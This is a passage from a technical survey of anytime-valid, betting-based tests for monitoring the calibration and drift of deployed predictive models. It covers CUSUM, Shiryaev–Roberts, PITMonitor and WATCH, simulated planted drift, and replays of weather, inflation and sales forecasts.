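All these figures for the bet assume that the gambler knows the true rate. If she bets on 25 percent when the true rate is 22 percent, she loses about 0.001 in log wealth per outcome and will probably never raise the alarm. If she instead spreads her initial wealth evenly over rates from 0 to 100 percent and the true rate is 25 percent, her average log wealth reaches the required level after about 780 outcomes instead of 406. If she spreads it only over rates from 20 to 40 percent, it takes about 535. An operator who can rule out implausible rates therefore saves about 245 outcomes, which is more than the number of extra outcomes the fixed test needs to raise its power from 80 to 90 percent.

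### Many groups and late labels

Now suppose the hospital monitors 20 groups and wants a 5 percent probability of any false alarm across all of them. As before, it multiplies the threshold by the number of tests, which raises it from 20 to 400 for each group. The logarithm of 400 is twice that of 20, so the average wait in a group whose rate has risen to 25 percent doubles from 406 to about 812 outcomes. A fixed test with the same correction needs 885 outcomes for 80 percent power, up from 418. Each additional group requires fewer extra outcomes than the one before. With 400 groups, the threshold would be 8,000 and the average wait about 1,220 outcomes.

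Raising the alarm when the average wealth of the 20 groups reaches 20 is at least as fast as waiting for one group to reach 400, because one group at 400 brings the average to 20 even if the others are at zero. If several groups are miscalibrated at once, the average reaches 20 sooner. However, the alarm then shows only that at least one group is miscalibrated, without formally identifying which.

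The larger problem with testing many groups is that each receives only part of the stream. If the hospital sees 20 outcomes a day, split evenly among 20 groups, each group gets one a day, so collecting 812 outcomes for a group takes more than two years. If all the groups deteriorate together, a pooled test needs only about 406 outcomes, or 20 days. But if only one group changes, the overall rate rises from 20 to 20.25 percent, and even a test designed to detect that exact change would need about 150,000 outcomes, or 21 years. Operators should therefore run both pooled and per-group tests, and limit the per-group tests to a few groups that matter.

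If a single group supplies all 20 outcomes a day, the hospital has plenty of data and the test takes about 20 days on average to detect a change in calibration. The average rises to about 110 days if each label arrives 90 days after the forecast because the hospital waits that long to see whether a patient returns. For the first 90 days after the change, every new label belongs to a forecast made before the change, so no test can detect it. The model issues about 2,200 miscalibrated forecasts before the alarm.

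The choice of test matters little here. Even moving from a fixed test with 80 percent power, which needs 418 outcomes, to a betting test with 90 percent power, which needs 840, adds only three weeks. If the hospital could forecast readmission within 45 days and use that as the outcome, it would save more than six weeks, provided the fault also showed up in the earlier readmissions.

Late labels also make the independence assumption more important. With 20 forecasts a day and a lag of 90 days, 1,800 forecasts have no outcome yet at any given time. If an influenza outbreak can affect many of them at once, the operator needs 1,800 of the interleaved series described earlier. Each series would receive one outcome every 90 days, so waiting for 406 outcomes would take about a century.

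## Controlled drift experiments: how quickly monitors notice a planted failure

In the hospital example, the readmission rate rose just as the test began, but a real predictor may work well for years before it fails. Researchers can measure the detection delay only if they know when the failure started, so they plant one. They run a predictor on familiar data, change the data at a known point and count the outcomes until the alarm. The results depend heavily on how the monitor treats the period before the change, when the predictor still works well.

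### What a long good period costs

Suppose the hospital's 20 percent forecasts are right for the first 20,000 patients, which is 1,000 days at 20 outcomes a day, and the true rate then rises to 25 percent. A gambler who bets on 25 percent throughout loses about 0.007 in log wealth per outcome while the forecasts are right, so her log wealth is typically about −140 when the rate rises. She then needs about 19,400 more outcomes to reach a wealth of 20, instead of 406, so each day of correct forecasts has added almost a day to the delay.

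Learning the bet from past outcomes solves only part of the problem. A gambler who re-estimates the rate after each outcome soon bets close to 20 percent and then loses little, but after the rate changes, outcomes from the good period dominate her estimates. After 1,000 outcomes at the new rate, the average over the whole record is only 20.2 percent.

The usual fix is to let new gamblers join as the stream goes on, so that one of them starts with fresh money close to the failure. To keep the 5 percent guarantee, the operator can divide a single dollar among them. The gambler who joins at outcome *t* gets *w*ₜ = 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)) of the dollar, and these shares (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1. The threshold for the gamblers' total wealth is still 20. To reach it, the gambler who joins just after the 20,000th outcome has to multiply her share, about one 400-millionth of a dollar, by 8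 billion. Because wealth grows exponentially, this takes her only about 3,100 outcomes.

Alternatively, every newcomer can bring a whole dollar. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, build monitors of this type from e-values. Their version of the Shiryaev–Roberts method adds up everyone's wealth:

*M*ₙ = *L*ₙ(*M*ₙ₋₁ + 1),

where *L*ₙ is the multiplier from the *n*th outcome and the 1 is the newcomer's dollar. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, follows only the richest gambler:

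*M*ₙ = *L*ₙ · max(*M*ₙ₋₁, 1).

In other words, it starts again with a new dollar whenever the wealth has fallen below 1.

These processes are not e-processes, because a new dollar is added with each outcome. Shin and colleagues call them e-detectors, which are non-negative processes whose expected value, whenever one stops, is at most the expected number of outcomes so far. Suppose the operator raises the alarm when the total reaches *b*. The total is then at least *b*, but its average cannot exceed the average number of outcomes so far. The average number of outcomes before a false alarm is therefore at least *b*.

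The table compares these methods in the hospital example. The threshold of 7,300 for Shiryaev–Roberts corresponds to one year of outcomes. The last two delays are slight overestimates because they count only the gambler who joins at the failure, although the others also contribute.

| Method | Alarm at | Guarantee if the forecasts are right | Average delay after 20,000 good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
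| Single product | 20 | at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm | 19,400 |
| One dollar divided over start times | 20 | at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm | 3,100 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | 7,300 | at least 7,300 outcomes on average before an alarm | 1,200 |

At the same threshold, the CUSUM chart never raises an alarm sooner than Shiryaev–Roberts, because CUSUM uses the largest of a set of nonnegative statistics and Shiryaev–Roberts uses their sum. A lower CUSUM threshold often still controls false alarms, but finding it requires knowing how the data behave before the change. Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts for operators who don't know this.

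### A chance of ever, or an average time between

An average time between false alarms is the weaker of the two guarantees in the table, because a monitor that offers only this will usually raise a false alarm eventually. A threshold of 20 can mean either at most a 5 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm or an average of at least 20 time steps before one. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) applies both guarantees to mortgage models, using a product with at most a 5 percent chance of ever crossing 20 and a restarting rule with a mean time to false alarm of at least 20 months.

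A long average time to a false alarm can also hide many early ones. Suppose a rule tosses a coin on the first day, raises the alarm at once if it lands heads, and otherwise waits until the 14,600th outcome. The average is about 7,300 outcomes, yet half of the rule's users get a false alarm immediately. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that e-detectors prevent this. (ARL is the average run length, the mean number of outcomes before an alarm when nothing has changed.) With a threshold of *b*, the probability of a false alarm within the first *t* outcomes is at most *t*/*b*. For the hospital, that limit is 1 percent in the first 73 outcomes and 10 percent in the first 730.

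The stricter guarantee slows detection. Shin and colleagues note that when the gamblers' starting shares add up to at most 1, the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so no bound on the delay holds for every possible change. When each new gambler starts with a whole dollar, a longer good period does not increase the worst-case delay. An operator who can investigate a false alarm in an afternoon should probably accept one a year to get the shorter delay. If an alarm would take a medical device off the market, the stricter guarantee makes more sense.

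### PITMonitor: betting on ranks

PITMonitor, which Farran published in March 2026, splits a single dollar among bets that start at different times. It tests whether the distribution of the PIT values has changed, while Arnold and colleagues' bets test whether that distribution is uniform.

The method relies on exchangeability, meaning that the observations have the same joint distribution in any order. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, describes this as a formal version of the assumption that the future looks like the past. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but draws from a distribution that changes halfway are not. If *t* values are exchangeable and have no ties, the latest is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest.

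PITMonitor uses this fact in three steps. It ranks each new PIT value among all those so far and converts the rank *R*ₜ into a conformal p-value,

*p*ₜ = (*R*ₜ − 1 + *V*ₜ)/*t*,

where *V*ₜ is a random number between 0 and 1 that smooths out the gaps between ranks. If the newest of 1,000 values is the 950th smallest, its p-value lies between 0.949 and 0.950. As long as the PIT values are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, even if the PIT values themselves are far from uniform.

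The monitor then uses a histogram of the earlier p-values to bet on the next one. Farran uses 100 bins and starts each with one imaginary observation. After 900 outcomes the histogram holds 1,000 observations, an average of ten per bin. If the next p-value falls in a bin that holds 20, the multiplier *e*ₜ is 100 × 20/1,000 = 2, and if the bin holds five, the multiplier is 0.5.

Finally, the monitor updates the total wealth of all the gamblers, who place the same bets but join at different times:

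*M*ₜ = *e*ₜ(*M*ₜ₋₁ + *w*ₜ), with *w*ₜ = 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)) and *M*₀ = 0.

This needs only one multiplication per outcome, however many gamblers have joined. After *t* outcomes, 1/(*t* + 1) of the dollar is still reserved for later gamblers. The sum of this reserve and the wealth in play starts at 1 and forms a fair bet, so Ville's inequality applies.

Late failures are harder for PITMonitor to detect, partly because of the small starting shares and partly because the histogram becomes slow to change. Suppose that after a failure the p-values fall evenly into only 50 of the 100 bins. If the failure follows 2,500 good outcomes, then 100 outcomes later each of those bins holds about 28 of 2,700 observations, and the multiplier is only 1.04. If it follows 25,000 good outcomes, the multiplier at the same point is 1.004. Meanwhile the signal fades, because the monitor ranks each new PIT value against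 a record that includes those since the failure, so the p-values drift back towards uniform. Farran suggests using fewer bins or resetting the histogram from time to time.

### Stability is not calibration

PITMonitor's null hypothesis is stability, so it does not react to a predictor that was always miscalibrated, but it can raise an alarm when a predictor becomes better calibrated. Farran recommends checking the PIT histogram after an alarm to see which way the calibration moved. An operator who recalibrates the predictor should also restart the monitor, because otherwise the improvement may trigger an alarm.

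To cover this gap, we must check whether the probabilities match the outcomes. We can do this with a validation set before deployment and with Arnold and colleagues' test on the stream. If the predictor passes on representative cases, a later PITMonitor alarm probably means that its calibration has deteriorated. Without such a check, the predictor could still be miscalibrated by any amount when PITMonitor raises no alarm.

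### Farran's planted failures

In Farran's simulation, a neural network uses several inputs to forecast a number as a normal distribution. He ran the network on 10,000 streams from FriedmanDrift, an artificial benchmark, each with 2,500 outcomes before the change and 2,500 after it. In the abrupt scenario, the relation between inputs and outcomes changed everywhere at once. In the gradual scenario, each of the first 500 outcomes after the change was equally likely to come from the old or the new relation. In the local scenario, the change affected only part of the input space and spread in three stages.

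He compared PITMonitor with seven drift detectors from river, a Python library for streaming data. The table shows PITMonitor and the three of those detectors with the fewest false alarms. Each delay is an average over the streams in which that monitor detected the change.

| Monitor | False alarms | Detected: abrupt / gradual / local | Mean delay: abrupt / gradual / local |
|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2% / 96.2% / 96.2% | 77 / 189 / 1,919 |
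| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1% / 99.1% / 99.1% | 27 / 27 / 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0% / 94.0% / 52.5% | 60 / 168 / 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8% / 90.0% / 22.0% | 405 / 666 / 2,050 |

PITMonitor's detection rate is the same in all three scenarios because it depends only on the false-alarm rate. Each monitor stops at its first alarm, so a stream with an alarm before the change counts as a miss. PITMonitor's detection and false-alarm rates add up to 100 percent, so it detected the change in every stream where it had not already raised a false alarm. The same is true of ADWIN. The planted failures were evidently large enough for both monitors to detect within 2,500 outcomes, so only the delays show which monitor is faster.

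ADWIN had by far the shortest delay. It keeps a window of recent data and adjusts the window's length when the average seems to have changed. Its false-alarm limit applies to each window separately, so false alarms can accumulate indefinitely as the stream grows. Its false-alarm rate of 0.9 percent was measured over 2,500 outcomes, and this experiment doesn't show what the rate would be over a million. PITMonitor's limit of 5 percent holds however long the stream runs. For an operator who plans to monitor a few thousand outcomes from a similar source, however, ADWIN was better on every measure in the table.

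The benchmark also suits ADWIN because the rival methods tracked the network's prediction errors, which grow when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. PITMonitor's main advantage should appear when the errors stay the same size but the stated uncertainty becomes wrong. Farran did not plant such a failure, which could come from, for example, a software update that halves every standard deviation.

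Four of the seven rival methods, including the Page–Hinkley detector, raised false alarms in more than 90 percent of streams. However, Farran ran all seven at the library's default settings, without adjusting them to these data. The high rates are a good reason not to trust the defaults, but they don't show how the methods perform with suitable thresholds.

PITMonitor also estimates when the change happened. After an alarm, it tries every possible starting point and picks the one after which the p-values look least uniform. The average error was 1.2 outcomes in the abrupt scenario and 6.8 in the gradual one, so an operator who gets the alarm 77 outcomes late can still identify almost exactly which forecasts to distrust. In the local scenario the average error was 1,839 outcomes, because the method tends to pick the strongest stage of the change instead of the first.

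PITMonitor's false-alarm rate is 3.8 percent, below the permitted 5 percent. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) proposes lower thresholds for such cases, which increase power and keep the false-alarm guarantee. They could shorten PITMonitor's delays a little but would not close the gap to ADWIN. A gambler who joins at the 2,501st outcome needs to gain 18.6 in log wealth, and lowering the threshold from 20 to 15 reduces that by only 0.3.

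### A CUSUM chart for calibration

Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, adapt the CUSUM chart to yes/no forecasts. Their chart bets that the true odds of an event are

*δ* · (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*γ*,

so ln *δ* and *γ* are the calibration intercept and slope under other names. With *δ* = 2 and *γ* = 1, the chart bets on 33 percent when the forecast is 20 percent. An event adds 0.51 to the log wealth, and a non-event subtracts 0.18. Whenever the log wealth falls below zero, the chart resets it to zero.

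Franck and colleagues set the alarm threshold by simulation. At each step, they draw 5,000 sets of artificial outcomes from the stated probabilities and update 5,000 simulated charts that have not yet raised an alarm. In their main experiment, the threshold is the level that only 0.5 percent of these charts exceed, so the chance of a false alarm is about 1 in 200 at every step, even if the forecasts vary a lot. The calculation uses only forecasts already issued, as the prequential principle requires. With calibrated forecasts, the average time to a false alarm was between 205 and 234 steps, close to the intended 200.

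With one outcome per step, the chart took an average of 37 outcomes to detect a doubling of the odds, 38 to detect a halving, 28 to detect a calibration slope of 0.5, and 43 to detect a slope of 2. These delays are shorter than most of PITMonitor's, but the chart allows a false alarm every 200 outcomes, so it would almost certainly have raised one before the change in Farran's streams. Each chart was also set up to detect exactly the error in the simulation.

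For a more realistic test, Franck and colleagues trained a neural network to distinguish vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs. The network's raw scores were badly overconfident. In the version trained on all types of image, the fitted slope was 0.17, so a score of 99 percent corresponded to a probability of only about 66 percent. The researchers therefore recalibrated the scores before monitoring.

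To plant a failure, they left birds and aeroplanes out of both training and recalibration. The chart, which was set to detect a slope of 0.5, ran for 3,500 images without an alarm. From image 3,501 on, half of the images showed birds or aeroplanes, and the alarm came at image 3,533, after the network had seen perhaps 16 images of the new types. That is fast for a threshold that allowed only one false alarm in about 100,000 images. When the training and recalibration data included birds and aeroplanes, the chart raised no alarm in 7,500 images.

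However, the delay of 33 images comes from a single stream in which the new types made up half the images from the start. As Franck and colleagues acknowledge, detection would probably take longer if the new types appeared only occasionally. Charts testing for higher odds or a lower slope detected the failure, but those testing for lower odds or a higher slope missed it. An operator who does not know which change to expect should run all four and allow for the additional false alarms.

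Franck and colleagues also explain why the Page–Hinkley detector did poorly in Farran's comparison. The detector is essentially the CUSUM chart under another name. Quality engineers set the chart's threshold to give a certain average time between false alarms, and that time depends on how variable the data are. Franck and colleagues say the literature on drift detection hardly discusses that variability.

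### Harmful and harmless changes

Suppose a hospital's model overstates risk for young patients and understates it for old ones. If the proportion of young patients rises, the distribution of PIT values changes and PITMonitor may raise an alarm, even though the model would give any patient the same forecast as before. Whether this matters depends on how the hospital uses the forecasts.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) introduced the idea of an anytime-valid test that reacts only to harmful changes. The operator chooses a tolerance and a loss with a fixed range, such as the error rate or the Brier score. Before deployment, the operator uses a validation set to compute an upper confidence bound on the expected loss. During deployment, the operator updates a lower confidence bound on the current loss after each outcome,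 and this bound is valid at all times simultaneously. The alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. If each bound has a 2.5 percent chance of error, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 percent.

This method combines a fixed validation set with a streaming test, and the size of the validation set limits how small an increase in error the test can detect. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, with 1,000 validation cases, the upper bound on the error rate was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured rate. With a tolerance of five points, the live error rate had to exceed the measured rate by about 7.5 points before an alarm was likely.

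They also tested a network trained on clean handwritten digits by feeding it distorted ones. With a tolerance of ten points, only shifted digits consistently caused an alarm, while motion blur or a zigzag line across the digits did not. To a human, shifting a digit is arguably the least serious of these distortions. In a second experiment, which used photographs, only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently reduced the coverage of the model's prediction sets (lists of labels that should contain the right one) by more than the five-point tolerance. A test for any change could have raised an alarm in the harmless cases too.

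When the data may drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas's test checks the average loss since deployment, so a long good period again delays detection. If the error rate rises by ten points after 10,000 good outcomes, the average passes a tolerance of five points only after another 10,000. To shorten this delay, they suggest starting a new test at every outcome and raising the alarm when any of them rejects. For tests at level α, a 1971 theorem by Gary Lorden then guarantees an average of at least 1/α outcomes before a false alarm, or 20 at the 5 percent level. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another change detector to the same problem and shows that its expected delay shrinks as the increase in loss grows.

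### WATCH: allowing for a new mix of cases

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) handles harmless changes differently. Its monitor computes a score for each case, such as the distance between prediction and outcome, and ranks it among earlier scores to get a conformal p-value. If the mix of cases changes, the monitor reweights earlier cases to match. When the share of young patients doubles, for example, each earlier young patient counts twice. If nothing else has changed and the weights are right, the p-values stay uniform.

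WATCH starts learning the weights from incoming inputs when a second monitor, which tracks only the inputs, detects a change. The combination of alarms also suggests a cause. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both do, the new cases are probably too different for reweighting to work. This diagnosis is not conclusive, because a simultaneous change in the inputs and in the relation would also trigger both alarms.

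In a test on US medical expenditure data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of cases after 500 of 3,000 outcomes. The model's 90 percent prediction intervals still covered at least 90 percent of outcomes, so no alarm was needed. On average over 200 runs, the unweighted monitor crossed its alarm threshold anyway, but WATCH did not. On photographs, WATCH raised no alarm for mild changes in brightness but did raise one when 70 percent of the images had the most severe change.

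They then changed the relation between inputs and outcomes and compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, with the tolerance set to zero. The table gives the mean delay over 200 runs, measured in number of outcomes. The first two columns of delays are for monitors with at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm. The last two are for versions that restart and average at least 20,000 outcomes before a false alarm.

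| Dataset | WATCH | Risk tracking | WATCH, restarts | Risk tracking, restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Prinster and colleagues emphasise that WATCH is more than three times as fast under the stricter guarantee, but restarts alone made risk tracking about four to five times as fast and removed most of that lead. On the bike-sharing data, the two were practically equal. Risk tracking needs more computation with restarts, because the work per outcome grows with the length of the stream. Processing outcomes in batches of 50 reduces that work, but it raised the delays to between 197 and 289.

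Restarts shortened WATCH's delays by only 12 to 18 percent, probably because its betting strategy already limits how much wealth it loses during a long good period. WATCH uses a variant of the Simple Jumper, which Hallberg Szabadváry describes in detail. The Simple Jumper divides its money among five options, one of which is not to bet, and redistributes a small share of the total evenly among them after every outcome. If that share is 0.1 percent, the money that never enters a bet ensures that at least 2.7 percent of the starting wealth remains after 2,500 outcomes, whereas the single product in the hospital example has no such minimum.

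The Simple Jumper's bets are straight lines, so they can profit only if the average p-value moves away from one half. If forecasts become too narrow, the PIT values and their ranks move towards both ends of their range, but the average p-value may stay the same. Hallberg Szabadváry adds curved bets, based on Legendre polynomials, that can detect this. The problem is less serious for WATCH when its score is the size of the error, because larger errors in either direction then push the p-values the same way.

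The main theorem in the first four versions of the WATCH paper was wrong because weighted p-values are not always independent. Prinster and colleagues now show this with a counterexample of three observations. The corrected theorem also requires that, given the values of the earlier observations, each new observation does not depend on their order. The null hypothesis in their experiments meets this condition, so the results are still valid.

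### Confirming a suspected change

Sometimes the operator already suspects a specific change. Suppose a model learned to diagnose a disease in a population where 10 percent had it, and a new hospital expects 20 percent. If patients with the disease look the same in both places, and so do patients without it, only the frequency of the disease has changed. This is called label shift. To correct for it, the operator multiplies the probability of disease by 0.20/0.10 = 2 and the probability of no disease by 0.80/0.90 = 0.89, then rescales the two to add up to 1. A forecast of 30 percent becomes 49 percent.

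*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) tests whether the outcomes support such a correction by betting on the corrected forecast against the original. In the example, each patient with the disease multiplies the wealth by 0.49/0.30 = 1.64, and each patient without it by 0.51/0.70 = 0.73. The operator must choose the correction before the test starts. The log wealth is the corrected forecast's total log score minus the original's, where a log score is the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome. A team that already tracks this difference only needs to compare it with ln 20, or about 3.

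Choi simulated a regression model with 50 training cases. When the original forecasts were right, the test raised a false alarm within 200 outcomes in 3.25 percent of 2,000 runs. When the proposed correction was right and the shift was one standard deviation of the outcomes, the test confirmed it within 50 outcomes with probability 0.963. A likelihood-ratio test planned for exactly 50 outcomes had a power of 0.993. This loss is much smaller than in most of the earlier comparisons, because the operator knows which correction to test.

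A good guess about the shift also improves the forecasts. With only ten outcomes from the new population, the average log loss was 1.79 without a correction, 1.65 with a correction estimated from those outcomes and 1.59 with the right correction known in advance. If the guess gets the size of the shift wrong, the test loses power but raises no additional false alarms. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) extends the method to other corrections that the operator fixes in advance, and notes that positive evidence can accumulate even when the label weights are inexact.

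The test is much less robust to a miscalibrated original model. Choi repeated the simulation without any label shift but with outcomes whose variance was twice what the model stated, and the test confirmed the correction in 36 percent of runs. With four times the stated variance, it did so in 91 percent. Rejecting the original forecasts was right, since they were wrong in these runs, but an operator would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the cause. The correction looked better than the original because it happened to widen the forecasts as well as shift them. PITMonitor would have ignored an error present from the start, but Choi's test counts it as evidence for the correction, so Choi advises checking the original model's calibration before deployment.

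## Replays of real forecasts: weather, inflation, store sales and mortgages

Planted failures start at a known time, but they may not resemble how real forecasts fail. To test a monitor on real data, researchers replay recorded forecasts and their outcomes through it in the original order, as if each outcome had just arrived.

Nobody knows the true probabilities behind real forecasts, so we cannot use a replay to determine whether an alarm was right or to measure the false-alarm rate or detection delay. Nobody acted on the alarms either. A weather service that got an alarm in 2011 would presumably have corrected its forecasts, which would have changed its 2012 record. In all four replays below, the researchers also produced at least some of the forecasts themselves, after the event.

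### Weather: a bias that reversed

Arnold and colleagues replayed forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and rainfall at 22 German weather stations, made 24, 48 and 72 hours ahead. They started from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' raw ensembles of 50 simulated outcomes, which fit individual stations poorly. After one year of data for estimating the first bets, a gambler betting on ranks passed a wealth of 100 million within 69 days for every station and variable at 24 hours. At 72 hours, where each of the three interleaved series gets only every third outcome, this took between 67 and 1,531 days.

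Forecasters therefore correct the ensembles statistically before using them. For temperature, Arnold and colleagues replaced each ensemble with a normal distribution whose mean was a linear function of the ensemble average and whose standard deviation depended on the ensemble's spread. They fitted separate corrections for April to September and October to March, using data from 2002 to 2008. They tested the corrected forecasts on about 1,870 days between January 2009 and March 2014.

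Arnold and colleagues used the first 366 of those days only to estimate the shape of the PIT distribution. After that, they bet with kernel density estimates, although beta densities had done better in their simulations. The real PIT histograms were often more complicated than a slope, a hump or a U, because several faults overlapped.

On the island of Helgoland, the 24-hour temperature forecasts were often too low. The gambler's wealth grew in the first half of each calendar year but not in the second, and separate density estimates for each half-year confirmed that the bias occurred only from January to June. The statistical correction had split the year at April and October, so each of its two seasons mixed biased months with unbiased ones, which suggests changing the season boundaries.

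The 24-hour wind forecasts for Schwerin were biased throughout, but the bias changed direction around the end of 2011, so the errors cancelled over the five years. Arnold and colleagues' hypothetical forecaster worried about the same kind of cancellation within a single year. A fixed test is most likely to miss this fault. The PIT histogram for the whole period looks close to uniform, and the gambler's final wealth was close to zero, so both would suggest that the forecasts were calibrated. But by the end of 2011 her wealth had exceeded 10 million, which gives a p-value below one in 10 million. That rejection remains valid whatever happened later.

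A separate fixed test for each calendar year would probably also have found this bias, because the reversal happened to fall at the end of a year. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that analysing sub-periods does not require e-values. The wealth curve is useful because it shows where to divide the record, which nobody knew in advance.

The 48-hour rain forecasts at Mannheim were too narrow in every sub-period, and the wealth grew steadily to about 100,000. The histogram for the full record also shows that the forecasts were too narrow, so dividing the record adds nothing.

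Arnold and colleagues tested 22 stations, three variables and three lead times, 198 streams in all, and discuss these three in detail. Even if every stream were calibrated, we would expect up to ten to pass the 5 percent threshold by chance. Multiplying the threshold by 198 to account for this raises it from 20 to 3,960 for 24-hour forecasts and to about 7,500 for 48-hour forecasts, which need the higher multi-step threshold. Schwerin and Mannheim are both well above these thresholds.

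### Inflation: nine models in three economies

Grob and colleagues replayed monthly forecasts of yearly consumer price inflation one, three, six and twelve months ahead. At the one-month horizon they had 470 forecasts for the United States, starting in 1986, 305 for Switzerland, starting in 2000, and 175 for the euro area, starting in late 2010. All three series end in April 2025. They re-estimated every model each month using only data up to that month, but in the 2025 versions, which may include revisions unavailable to forecasters at the time.

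The nine models range from simple to fairly elaborate. The no-change forecast centres a normal distribution on the latest inflation rate, and the rolling mean centres one on the average of the last 20 months. The ARIMA model predicts the next change in inflation from the last one. Three Bayesian vector autoregressions (VARs), which differ only in their prior assumptions, forecast about 20 economic series jointly. The dynamic factor model condenses such series into a few common factors, and the distributional random forest combines many decision trees. The ninth model treats the last 20 inflation rates as an ensemble.

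The table shows results at the one-month horizon for the eight models that produce PIT values. Each cell gives the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the full sample, followed by the highest wealth in the streaming test. Grob and colleagues regard a p-value of 0.01 or a wealth of about 100 as a clear rejection.

| Model | United States | Euro area | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-change | 0.16; 1,870 | 0.66; 1,210 | 0.20; 2 |
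| ARIMA | 0.26; 18,200 | 0.52; 200 | 0.11; 1 |
| Rolling mean | < 0.001; 2 × 10³⁴ | 0.15; 3 × 10⁷ | 0.02; 3 × 10⁹ |
| Bayesian VARs (three) | 0.31–0.40; 10²²–10³⁰ | 0.16–0.23; 10¹⁵–10²⁹ | 0.86–0.97; 200–20,000 |
| Dynamic factor model | 0.10; 97,000 | 0.82; 2 × 10⁷ | 0.06; 1 |
| Random forest | < 0.001; 5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.004; 113 | < 0.001; 10⁷ |

The euro-area factor model is the clearest case of a short failure that a full-sample test misses. The streaming test's wealth stayed near 1 until late 2022, then rose to 19 million. The model's forecasts were too narrow in 2022 and 2023, after the pandemic, and approximately right in the other years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does not detect the failure because two bad years out of more than 14 hardly change the overall distribution of the PIT values.

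The US factor model's forecasts were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s. These faults partly offset each other, so the histogram for the whole period looks nearly flat, and the p-value in Grob and colleagues' table is 0.097. (Their text gives 0.97, which seems to be a misprint.) The gambler's wealth climbed to 97,000 in the 1990s, then fell in the early 2000s because she was still betting that the forecasts were too wide. It rose again briefly during the financial crisis of 2008–09, when the forecasts were again too narrow and her bets had adjusted. From 2010 the forecasts were about right. Most of the evidence against the US ARIMA and no-change forecasts also dates from the 1990s.

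The Bayesian VARs were overconfident almost everywhere. In the United States, the evidence against them jumped during the financial crisis. In the euro area, it came with the inflation surge of 2021–22, and one of the three VARs had crossed the formal threshold at the three-month horizon by the middle of 2021. The VARs may have been overconfident partly because they add up the variances of the monthly steps as if errors in different months were independent, which makes the total too small if errors tend to go in the same direction. The no-change forecast instead takes its standard deviation from its own past errors at each horizon.

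At the twelve-month horizon in the euro area, between 9 and 10 percent of the VARs' PIT values were exactly 0 or 1. In ordinary computer arithmetic, a normal distribution gives a PIT of exactly 1 only when the outcome is more than about eight standard deviations above the forecast. The test skips these outcomes, but its wealth still reached 10⁵² to 10⁷⁸. Since each of the 12 interleaved series contained only about 14 outcomes, most of that wealth must come from a few outcomes to which the forecasts gave almost no probability.

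However, the VARs' high p-values at one month are weaker evidence for streaming tests than they seem. The US histogram for the whole period has a visible U shape, which the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test misses because it is weak in the tails. A fixed test designed for U shapes would probably have rejected the VARs too, although it would not have shown when they failed.

The US rolling mean failed at the opposite times. The test's wealth rose in calm periods and dropped sharply in 2008–09 and 2021–23, which suggests the forecasts were too wide except in a crisis. The Swiss random forest's forecasts were also too wide, and the evidence against them passed 100 between 2010 and 2017. The test's wealth dipped in 2017–18, when the forecasts became biased instead, and grew again once the bets had adapted.

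Grob and colleagues conclude that the simpler models often represented uncertainty more reliably. That is true relative to the VARs, but at one month the ARIMA and no-change forecasts both failed the test in the United States and the euro area, with wealth reaching at least 200, and passed only in Switzerland.

### Store sales: what the auditor can see

In the weather and inflation replays, the gambler learned only from earlier PIT values. Antonov and colleagues study what happens when she can also see other information, such as a calendar of promotions. They test forecasts of a single quantile and define calibration relative to the information *H* that the auditor has before each outcome. For a forecast of the 70 percent quantile, the requirement is

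P(outcome ≤ forecast | *H*) = 0.7

every time, which is a stricter requirement the more information *H* contains.

Suppose a shop runs promotions on half of its days, chosen at random. Demand stays at or below the forecast on 60 percent of promotion days and 80 percent of other days, so the overall rate is exactly 70 percent. To an auditor who sees only whether each past outcome was above the forecast, the record looks like independent tosses of a coin with a 70 percent chance of heads. No betting strategy based on that record can make money on average.

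An auditor with the promotions calendar bets on 60 percent before promotion days and on 80 percent before other days. Her log wealth grows by about 0.024 per day, so her wealth reaches 20 after about 124 days on average.

Antonov and colleagues prove this in general. If forecasts are calibrated relative to a smaller body of information but not a larger one, every bet that uses only the smaller body is still fair. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, and the expected log wealth never rises above zero. The coarse audit is valid but cannot detect this fault, even with more outcomes. If a coarse audit does raise an alarm, that is also valid evidence against the stricter requirement, because forecasts that meet the stricter requirement also meet the weaker one.

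The information can come from the record itself. In one simulation, outcomes fell below the forecast at the correct overall rate, but whether each one did depended on whether the previous one had. An auditor who took the previous outcome into account when setting the stake raised an alarm quickly in most settings, while one who ignored it usually raised an alarm only near the end of the 1,460 days or not at all.

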